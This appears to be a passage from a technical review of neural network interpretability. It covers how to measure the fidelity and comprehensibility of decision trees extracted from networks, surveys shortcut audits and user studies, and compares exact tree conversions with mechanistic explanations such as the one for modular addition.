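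This measure compares only the trees' predictions. Trees that test different features can agree on every record if those features always vary together, so an evaluator should also check whether the trees test the same features.

### Choosing the test inputs

A fidelity score applies only to the distribution of the test inputs. Held-out records are suitable when the user expects future inputs to be similar, and generated inputs can supplement them where records are scarce.

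All of the one-test tree's errors lie where x1 is between 0.75 and 0.875. The tree always answers "high" in that strip, which gives it a fidelity of 87.5 per cent there. If a share q of inputs falls in the strip, spread evenly within it, overall fidelity is 1 − q/8. That is 98.4 per cent when inputs are spread evenly over the whole input space, but 93.8 per cent when half of them fall in the strip. Reporting fidelity separately for different parts of the input space lets users recalculate the average for their own mix of inputs.

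Rare classes need their own test because they hardly affect overall agreement. Jacobs and colleagues examined a random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017, a data set of simulated network attacks. The test data contained about 680,000 examples of one attack but only three of Heartbleed, which tricks a server into revealing the contents of its memory. Getting all three wrong would lower overall agreement by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Even a perfect score on them is weak evidence, since a model that matched only 37 per cent of such cases would still have a 5 per cent chance of matching all three.

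Trustee's tree had a fidelity of 0.99 to the random forest it explained, and it separated the Heartbleed attacks with a single test of whether the server's largest reply exceeded a threshold. Jacobs and colleagues then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that, unlike those in the training data, closed the connection after the leak. The forest missed all of them. The new replies were about as large as the old ones, so the tree's test should still have caught the attacks. If it did, the tree and the forest disagreed on nearly all the new attacks, despite near-perfect agreement on the original data.

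### Agreement for different reasons

Even perfect fidelity doesn't show that a tree tests the features the network relies on. If several features carry the same information in the test data, the tree can use one and the network another, and their predictions on that data can still all match.

Jacobs and colleagues found such a case in a convolutional network that uses the first 784 bytes of each session to separate VPN traffic from other traffic. Its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9 per cent. Trustee extracted a tree with three tests, each on a single byte, that matched the network on every test input. These bytes revealed a flaw in the data. Recordings of ordinary traffic always included an Ethernet header, but about 90 per cent of VPN recordings did not. The same byte position therefore held different information in the two classes, so the network could tell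 them apart without learning anything about VPNs.

The researchers then replaced those three bytes in the VPN sessions with values typical of ordinary traffic. The tree would now misclassify every VPN session, but the network's F1 stayed at 0.955. The network could use other shortcuts, and its F1 fell to 0.398 only when the researchers altered the first 128 bytes. The tree had correctly shown that the network relied on shortcuts, but it was wrong about which bytes the network needed.

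Trustee's trees pointed to shortcuts in other systems too:

- An intrusion detector had an F1 of 0.999 on CIC-IDS-2017. Its tree mainly tested a packet field that reveals whether traffic came from inside or outside the network, which in this data set separated normal traffic from attacks. On real traffic from a university campus, the detector's average F1 was 0.28 and it recognised none of 1,344 denial-of-service attempts.
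- Kitsune, a group of small neural networks, scores how unusual traffic is. A tree with three branches reproduced its scores with an R² of 0.94, mostly by measuring the number of packets. When the researchers spread an attack's packets over more time, its scores fell into the normal range.

The extracted trees had fidelities of at least 0.99 in all seven systems that Jacobs and colleagues studied, and all seven systems had confirmed or possible flaws of this kind. They warn that seven reproducible cases don't represent the whole field. The audits required experts who knew the packet formats, since Trustee doesn't identify which tests are shortcuts.

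Changing inputs tests a surrogate's explanation more directly than measuring agreement does. An evaluator can alter the features that the tree tests and see whether the network's output changes as the tree predicts, then alter features that the tree does not use and see whether the output stays the same. The one-test tree fails the second check. At x1 = 0.8, lowering x2 from 0.5 to 0 changes the network's class from high to low, but the tree predicts "high" both times. Hada and colleagues' tree for VGG16 passed a similar check. When they kept only the 17 per cent of internal features that the tree used, the network's predictions stayed almost the same.

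Researchers still haven't settled on a single test. Monke and colleagues (2025) point out that different measures of whether an explanation matches its model often contradict one another, and that some desirable properties, such as completeness and compactness, conflict.

### Measuring size

The simplest measures of comprehensibility count parts of the model. The number of leaves measures the size of the whole tree, depth is the length of its longest path, and average path length reflects the work needed to classify a typical input. The number of features per test matters most for oblique trees. The table applies these measures to five classifiers for the worked network, again with evenly spread inputs.

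| Classifier | Leaves | Depth | Average path length | Features per test | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "high" | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 85.9% |
| x1 ≥ 0.875 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 98.4% |
| The same, then x1 − x2 ≥ 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 1.88 | 1.5 | 99.2% |
| The same, then x1 + x2 ≥ 1.75 | 4 | 3 | 2.74 | 1.67 | 100% |
| Exact tree built neuron by neuron | 10 | 4 | 3.06 | 1.78 | 100% |

The one-test tree has two leaves, compared with 10 in the exact classifier, and its fidelity is 1.6 percentage points lower. But the four-leaf tree, which applies the network's three exact rules in order, loses no fidelity. The exact classifier's 10 leaves therefore reflect how the conversion works as well as how complicated the network's classes are. An evaluator should simplify an exact tree before comparing a surrogate with it.

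### Unnecessary tests in tree paths

Path length can overstate how many conditions are needed to explain a decision. In the 10-leaf tree, the input (0.9, 0.4) passes four tests, which establish that x1 > x2, x1 + x2 > 1, x1 > 0.75 and x1 ≥ 0.875. The last condition alone guarantees the class "low", so a reader who took the whole path as the explanation would wrongly conclude that x2 mattered to the class. The other three conditions are still needed to compute the score, because they determine which formula applies.

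Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that even the smallest possible tree can have this problem. Suppose the answer is "yes" if at least one of m yes-or-no features is "yes". Whichever feature the tree tests first, a "yes" settles the answer and a "no" leaves the same question about the remaining features. The longest path to a "yes" answer therefore tests m − 1 features that are "no" before reaching one that is "yes", although that last feature alone is enough to explain the answer.

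The four-leaf tree for the worked network has the same structure, because the class is "low" if any of its three conditions holds. An input that reaches "low" only at the third test has a path of three conditions, but x1 + x2 ≥ 1.75 alone is enough to make the class "low".

Unnecessary tests are also common in practice. Izza and colleagues examined published trees from algorithms that search for the best small tree, and found that between 55 and 75 per cent of paths contained at least one unnecessary test. One path tested five features when two were enough. In a tree for evaluating cars, 86 per cent of paths had unnecessary features, and on average 45 per cent of the features on those paths were unnecessary.

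The share of a decision tree's paths that contain unnecessary tests varies with the learning algorithm. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) compares two algorithms on a data set about mortality. One, limited to six levels, produced a tree with unnecessary tests on 8 per cent of its paths. The other produced a 26-level tree with unnecessary tests on 61 per cent of its paths.

An algorithm can remove the unnecessary tests from a path in time proportional to the number of features times the size of the tree. It drops one feature at a time and searches the tree for a leaf with a different class that an input could now reach. If it finds one, it restores the feature. The resulting explanation contains no unnecessary features, but it may not be the shortest one, which is NP-hard to find. In an oblique tree, several tests can share a feature, so the algorithm would have to drop whole conditions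 instead and use linear programs to check which leaves an input could reach.

Izza and colleagues conclude that trees shouldn't count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. But anyone with the tree can use their algorithm to shorten its paths almost instantly, which weakens that conclusion. The result still shows that people shouldn't present an unshortened path as the reason for a decision.

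### Experiments with people

Counting leaves is useful only if people find smaller trees easier to use. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, tested this with trees that classify animals by features such as feathers or fins. All 69 participants did the first task, and 52 answered all 98 questions. This smaller group consisted of 26 students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other IT specialists.

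| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% |
| Say which features would have to change to give another class | 87.7% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% |
| Find an unusual property of a class | 72.8% |

How far down the tree participants had to read to answer a question affected difficulty most. Questions that required reading further down took longer and seemed harder, even in trees of the same size. The number of leaves was the best simple measure of a whole tree's difficulty. Across 11 trees, its correlation with average difficulty ratings was 0.97, compared with 0.57 for depth. But tree size had little effect on whether participants answered correctly.

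Presentation affected participants' preferences about as much as tree size did. When comparing pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, they preferred a 4-leaf tree to a 10-leaf one by 1.92 points on average, a diagram to plain text by 2.31, and meaningful feature names by 1.54. Experience also mattered, with experts answering 89 per cent of the unusual-property questions correctly and students 64 per cent.

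Piltaver and colleagues caution against applying these results to large trees, because theirs had at most 11 leaves. Each test in their trees also used a single, familiar feature. The study therefore supports leaf count as a measure of comprehensibility for small axis-aligned trees, but provides little evidence about oblique trees whose tests each combine hundreds of pixels.

Decision tables may be easier to understand than trees. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and co-workers asked business students with no experience of any of these formats to classify cases, check statements against a model and judge whether two models were equivalent. The students did best with decision tables in which every case matches exactly one entry. Their answers were less accurate and less confident when the models were larger.

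Linear formulas need separate evidence, and *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides it. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw its coefficients and others only its predictions, and the model used either two features or eight. All versions made the same predictions, except for one unusual apartment.

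Participants who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, and those who saw the eight-feature formula were worst. But neither showing the formula nor using fewer features made people follow the model's advice more closely, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

Seeing the formula also made people worse at spotting a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who saw the coefficients corrected the overestimate less than those who saw only the prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout, because the difference almost disappeared when they told participants on screen that the apartment was unusual.

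A region's exact formula is also a linear model with visible coefficients, so showing it could have the same drawback. The margin or the number of training records in the region might serve as a similar warning that an input is unusual, but this experiment tested neither.

Results also depend on the task. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), participants used explanations to judge which model was more accurate, and the number of features had no detectable effect. A short formula can therefore help people predict a model's output without helping them judge how accurate the model is.

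### What to report

Anyone who publishes an extracted tree or rule set should report:

- the source and number of the test inputs, and confirmation that none of them took part in the fitting
- fidelity, next to the fidelity of always giving the network's most common answer
- the accuracy of both the network and the extracted model on true labels
- precision and recall for each class, with the number of test inputs in each, or R² and the largest error if the output is a number
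- coverage, and how the fidelity figure counts uncovered inputs
- fidelity near the boundary between classes, on rare groups and on inputs that differ from the training data
- agreement between repeated extractions, and whether they test the same features
- how the network responds to changes in the features that the model tests and in those it ignores
- the number of leaves or rules, the features per test, and the average path length before and after removing unnecessary tests
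- for any claim that people understand the model, who took part, what they had to do and how often they noticed its mistakes

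## Judging whether the rewriting makes a network easier to understand

An exact tree has perfect fidelity and full coverage, but these scores don't show whether the tree helps anyone understand the network. Researchers disagree about whether it does, partly because they mean different things by "understanding".

### The case for the tree

Rewriting a network as a decision tree gives every input a path that a person can check, whereas the network alone returns a score without reasons. Because the tree is exact, everything on that path is also true of the network.

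In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) discusses a proposed legal right to an explanation of automated decisions. Lipton argues that a useful explanation must rest on falsifiable claims and offer a way to contest them. An exact path meets both requirements, since a rejected loan applicant could point out that the lender recorded the wrong income, and anyone could then recalculate the tests and the score.

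Converting a network can also show that it is simpler than it looks. Monke and colleagues found that some of their non-linear networks turned into trees with a single linear formula, which suggests that the networks were more complicated than the data required. Trees can also speed up verification, as Chang and colleagues showed for small controllers.

In the first version of the abstract, dated 11 October 2022, Aytekin called neural networks "interpretable by design" and the black-box view of them "obsolete". In the third version, dated two weeks later, Aytekin claims only that the equivalence with decision trees provides a better understanding of neural networks and "paves the way to tackle their black-box nature". Aytekin also warns there that a first layer of 64 neurons would produce at least 2⁶⁴ branches before pruning.

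The softer wording is easier to defend, because the theorem is about outputs and holds equally for a tree with five leaves and one with 2⁶⁴. Aytekin still calls the x² network straightforward to interpret, which is fair for a network that reduces to five formulas in one variable.

### The case against it

An exact tree is a list of cases that can be exponentially longer than the network. Its tests also combine features. The first test in Aytekin's half-moon tree is −0.98x − 0.49y + 0.95 > 0, which a reader can draw as a line. For an image with 784 pixels, the same kind of test has 784 coefficients, and so does the formula at the leaf. These tests and formulas use only pixels, even if the network has learned to detect collars or sleeves.

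Monke and colleagues describe their trees as "too complex to understand" without further simplification, so they summarise them with feature importance. Yet they conclude that the conversion makes decisions more understandable and avoids the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They have no evidence from users for this, and they suggest a user study as future work.

Tests that combine features can be easy to read. *Explaining Multivariate Decision Trees* (Carbonnel, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a tree with two tests for deciding whether to buy a car. It rejects any car that seats only two people or has a low safety rating, then accepts any other car whose price or maintenance cost is below "high". Trees of this kind were on average 1 per cent more accurate than ordinary trees with one more level. A network's tests are harder to read because they usually use a weighted sum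 of all the features, and few such sums correspond to anything with a name.

Even when each test is clear, a path can include unnecessary tests like those Izza and colleagues found. In *From Decision Trees to Explained Decision Sets*, Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that decision trees themselves need explaining because such tests are so common.

### Whether a person can simulate the model

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from an input and the model's parameters in a reasonable time. For trees, Lipton distinguishes the size of the whole model from the work needed for one prediction, because a tree can have many leaves but short paths.

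The number of multiplications gives a rough measure of the work for one prediction. The figures below are for full trees, before pruning.

| Network | Multiplications in the network | Multiplications on one tree path |
|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, three hidden layers of 32 | 2,144 | 194 |
| 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 | 7,950 | 16,464 |

The tree therefore saves work if the network has few inputs and wide layers, but adds work if it has many inputs and narrow layers. Even in the favourable case, a person would have to carry out 96 tests, and the whole tree would have thousands of reachable leaves. Lipton argues that deep trees can be less transparent than compact networks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies the same standard and keeps its trees simulatable by limiting their depth. An exact conversion can't limit the depth, because the network determines it.

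Lipton also describes decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. A test such as "diastolic blood pressure over 150" meets this standard, but a weighted sum of 50 medical measurements usually doesn't. Even the coefficients of a simple linear model can mislead. Lipton notes that the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age.

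### Whether a computer can answer questions about it

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models by how hard it is to answer questions about their decisions. It considers classifiers whose features and outputs are all yes-or-no. In the table, "fast" means the time grows at most polynomially with the model's size. The other entries are classes of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

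| Question | Decision tree | Linear classifier | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few features must change to change the class? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these feature values guarantee the class? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of values that guarantees the class? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these values are in the class? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

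Every question is easier to answer for trees than for networks, since Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones. Between trees and linear classifiers, one question is easier to answer for trees and another for linear classifiers.

The method for finding the fewest feature changes that would alter an input's class shows why a tree helps. It works upwards from the leaves. A leaf gets the value 0 if its class differs from the input's current class, and infinity otherwise. Each test gets the value of the branch the input takes or 1 plus the value of the other branch, whichever is smaller. The value at the root is the smallest number of features that must change. This works because no path tests the same feature twice. A network has no such structure. It can imitate any logical formula, for example by computing "not x" as ReLU(1 − x), so questions about networks are at least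 as hard as questions about formulas.

These results don't apply directly to a tree built from a network, because Barceló and colleagues' trees test one feature at a time. An oblique tree with a single test is a linear classifier, so counting is #P-complete even for that tree.

Checking whether a given set of feature values guarantees the class can also become hard. Carbonnel and colleagues show this with a tree that tests a series of conditions and returns 0 if all of them hold and 1 otherwise. The class is 1 for every input exactly when no input satisfies all the conditions. If the conditions are linear inequalities over yes-or-no features, nobody knows a fast way to decide in general whether such an input exists.

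If all the features are real numbers, the check takes one linear program for each leaf with a different class. To test whether x1 = 0.9 is enough to make the class "low" in the worked network, the computer fixes x1 at 0.9, lets x2 vary, and checks whether any of the seven "high" leaves in the 10-leaf tree is reachable. None is reachable, so x1 = 0.9 is enough. Repeating this check, as in Izza and colleagues' procedure, removes all unnecessary features in time polynomial in the size of the tree.

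But the tree may be exponentially larger than the network, which can cancel the gain. If a computer could quickly turn every network into an ordinary tree of moderate size, it could also solve NP-complete problems quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. If they are right, the conversion must take a long time for some networks. It is worthwhile mainly when the network has few inputs, which keeps the number of regions manageable, and when someone has many questions to ask, since the conversion happens only once.

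Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability. The measure is based on the hardest cases, and its ranking of models depends on which questions are asked. Also, a computer may instantly answer a question about a tree that no person could read.

### A shorter description that a list of regions misses

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains a network without listing its cases. The network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and returns the remainder after division by 59, so 40 and 30 give 11. It is a small transformer with fixed attention weights, which leaves a single layer of 512 ReLU neurons between linear maps. After training, it answered all 3,481 pairs correctly.

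Earlier studies had found that such networks place the numbers around a circle. The number a is at the angle ka, where k is one of a few frequencies for which 59 steps lead back to the starting point. The network averages the points for a and b, which gives a point on the line through the centre at the angle k(a + b)/2. The ReLU layer then has to double this angle. One of the earlier studies had tried every input and confirmed that the layer does this, but hadn't explained how.

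Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has its own phase, φ, a fixed angle that shifts its input. Leaving aside a factor that all neurons with the same frequency share, the neuron computes ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)). It contributes this to the score of each possible answer c with a weight proportional to cos(kc + 2φ). The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum over all neurons approximates an integral over the full circle:

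∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve. With eight evenly spaced neurons, the rectangles for the correct answer add up to 0.79. With 16, they add up to 0.69, close to the exact value of 0.67.

#### How well the explanation holds

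Yip and colleagues tested this explanation by using it to put an upper bound on the layer's error without running every input. Because the curve's slope never exceeds 2, they could calculate the rectangles' largest possible error from the neurons' phases and weights alone. The calculation also allows for output phases that aren't exactly twice the input phases. It covers only the non-linear part of ReLU, |x|/2, because the other part, x/2, is linear and easy to handle separately.

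For the main network's four frequencies, the guaranteed limits on the relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70. The actual errors, found by trying every input, were between 0.03 and 0.05. Any limit below 1 means the explanation accounts for part of what the layer does. However, these limits are more than ten times the actual errors and don't prove that the network always answers correctly. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to errors that partly cancel between places where the rectangles are crowded and places where they are sparse. They don't know how to calculate this effect efficiently.

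The explanation also needed a correction. The shared factor, |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, should make the scores small for some pairs, but a formula without it fitted the scores better (R² of 0.98, compared with 0.86). This is because most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which raises the correct answer's score when the shared factor is close to zero.

The fit also varied between networks. Of 151 networks trained from different starting points, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in all their neurons. Across these 100 networks, the actual errors were below 0.1 for 82 per cent of the frequencies.

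#### What the list of cases leaves out

A list of regions for this network would need at most one entry per pair of numbers, so it would amount to an addition table. Yip and colleagues regard checking every input as a "null interpretation", because it gives no understanding of how the layer works. With 59 scores for each of the 3,481 pairs, the table would contain 205,379 numbers, or about half that if a + b and b + a shared an entry. The maps into and out of the neurons contain 60,416 numbers, while describing each neuron by a frequency, a phase and a weight takes only 1,536.

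The list of activation patterns leaves out how the neurons relate to one another. In the integral description, the neurons that are on for a given frequency are roughly those with phases in one half of the circle, and that half rotates as a + b changes. The list records the neurons as 512 on-off states in no meaningful order. Each region's formula then adds their contributions together, so a reader can no longer see that they are samples of the same curve.

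#### Related results from 2025 and 2026

Two papers prove that wave-shaped weights are enough for modular addition. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives each neuron cosine weights with a random phase for each of the two input numbers, and sets the output phase to the sum of those two phases. The probability that the network's answer is correct then approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. If the two input phases are equal, the output phase is twice the input phase, which matches what Yip and colleagues found. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for weights shaped like square waves. Both proofs are about constructed networks, so they don't show that trained networks work this way.

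Counting linear pieces can still show what a network cannot do. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) considers networks with one hidden layer that add m numbers and return the remainder after division by p. Suppose all the numbers start at 0 and change one at a time to 1. The correct answer returns to 0 about m/p times, but each ReLU neuron can bend the scores only once. The number of neurons must therefore grow at least in proportion to m/p.

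Modular addition is an unusually favourable example, because researchers already knew the task's exact mathematical structure. A network trained on credit records may have no comparably short description. But the example shows that a network can have a simpler explanation even when its exact tree is long.

### Predicting new inputs and the effects of changes

An exact tree covers every input, but a person who has read only some of its leaves can't predict the output in other regions. By contrast, Yip and colleagues' integral applies to all pairs of numbers, so someone who knows the frequencies and phases can estimate the scores for any pair without looking them up.

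The tree can also predict how some changes inside the network affect its score. Switching off z2 in the worked network is the same as always taking the "off" branch at z2's tests. For the input (0.9, 0.4), the next test is then x1 − x2 − 0.5 > 0. This fails because the left side is exactly 0, so the tree's score rises from 0.4 to 1. The network with z2 switched off also gives 1.

Simplifying the tree can remove this ability. The four-leaf tree for the worked network's classes is much easier to read, but it has no separate test for z2, so a reader can't tell what switching that neuron off would do. Changing a weight or bias is awkward even in the full tree, since changing the bias of z3 alters four tests and four leaf formulas.

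Predicting the effect of a change in the real world is harder still. Lipton describes a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The association was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have given them less treatment, and the prediction would no longer have been accurate. An exact formula could show the unexpected coefficient, but someone with medical knowledge would still have to explain it.

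### Choosing a simple model from the start

Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, argues for using models that people can interpret in the first place. An exact tree avoids the common objection that an explanation of a black box may not match the model, but not the objection that a simpler model might have been good enough.

A simpler model probably would have worked for the credit data, since Sudjianto and colleagues could often reduce their network to a single logistic regression. Lipton notes that FICO, which supplied the data, uses logistic regression for its own credit models and gives interpretability as a reason.

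The argument is weaker for images and other raw data, where simple models of the inputs tend to be less accurate. A fair comparison also needs a simple model that people can read, and it should require the network to beat that model by a margin that matters for the decision.

### A guide to choosing a method

The number of inputs and neurons largely determines whether an exact rewriting of the whole network is practical. For typical networks, the one-layer formula gives these rough numbers of regions:

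| Hidden neurons | 2 inputs | 4 inputs | 10 inputs | 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 386 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 211 | 6,196 | 617,000 | 1 million |
| 100 | 5,051 | 4.1 million | 19 trillion | 10³⁰ |

A computer can handle most of these lists, but none is short enough for a person to take in at once. With two inputs, four neurons give about 11 regions, as many as the largest tree in Piltaver and colleagues' experiment with people. Reading a whole exact tree therefore requires a tiny network or a tree that simplifies well.

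The best method also depends on the purpose. The boundary between the two columns below is approximate, and adding inputs usually matters more than adding neurons.

| Purpose | Up to about 4 inputs and a few dozen neurons | Many inputs or a large network |
|---|---|---|
| Explain one decision | The exact formula, its margin, and the feature values that guarantee the class | The exact formula and, if practical, its margin |
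| Prove that the network behaves as required | An exact tree without infeasible paths | A verification tool that works on the network directly |
| Answer many questions about which features matter | An exact tree, preferably with real-valued features | A solver that handles one question at a time |
| Get an overview | A simplified exact tree or a small surrogate | A small surrogate, with its fidelity |
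| Learn how the network computes its answer | The neurons' weights, with the regions as supporting evidence | Internal features and parts of the network |
| Build a new model for important decisions | A small tree or a short linear model, unless a network is clearly better | The same, if the features have clear meanings |

For images, a tree that tests the network's internal features, like the one Hada and colleagues built, is usually more informative than one that tests pixels. Someone who needs to audit only past decisions can use a data-guided tree built from the records of those decisions, even if the network is fairly large.
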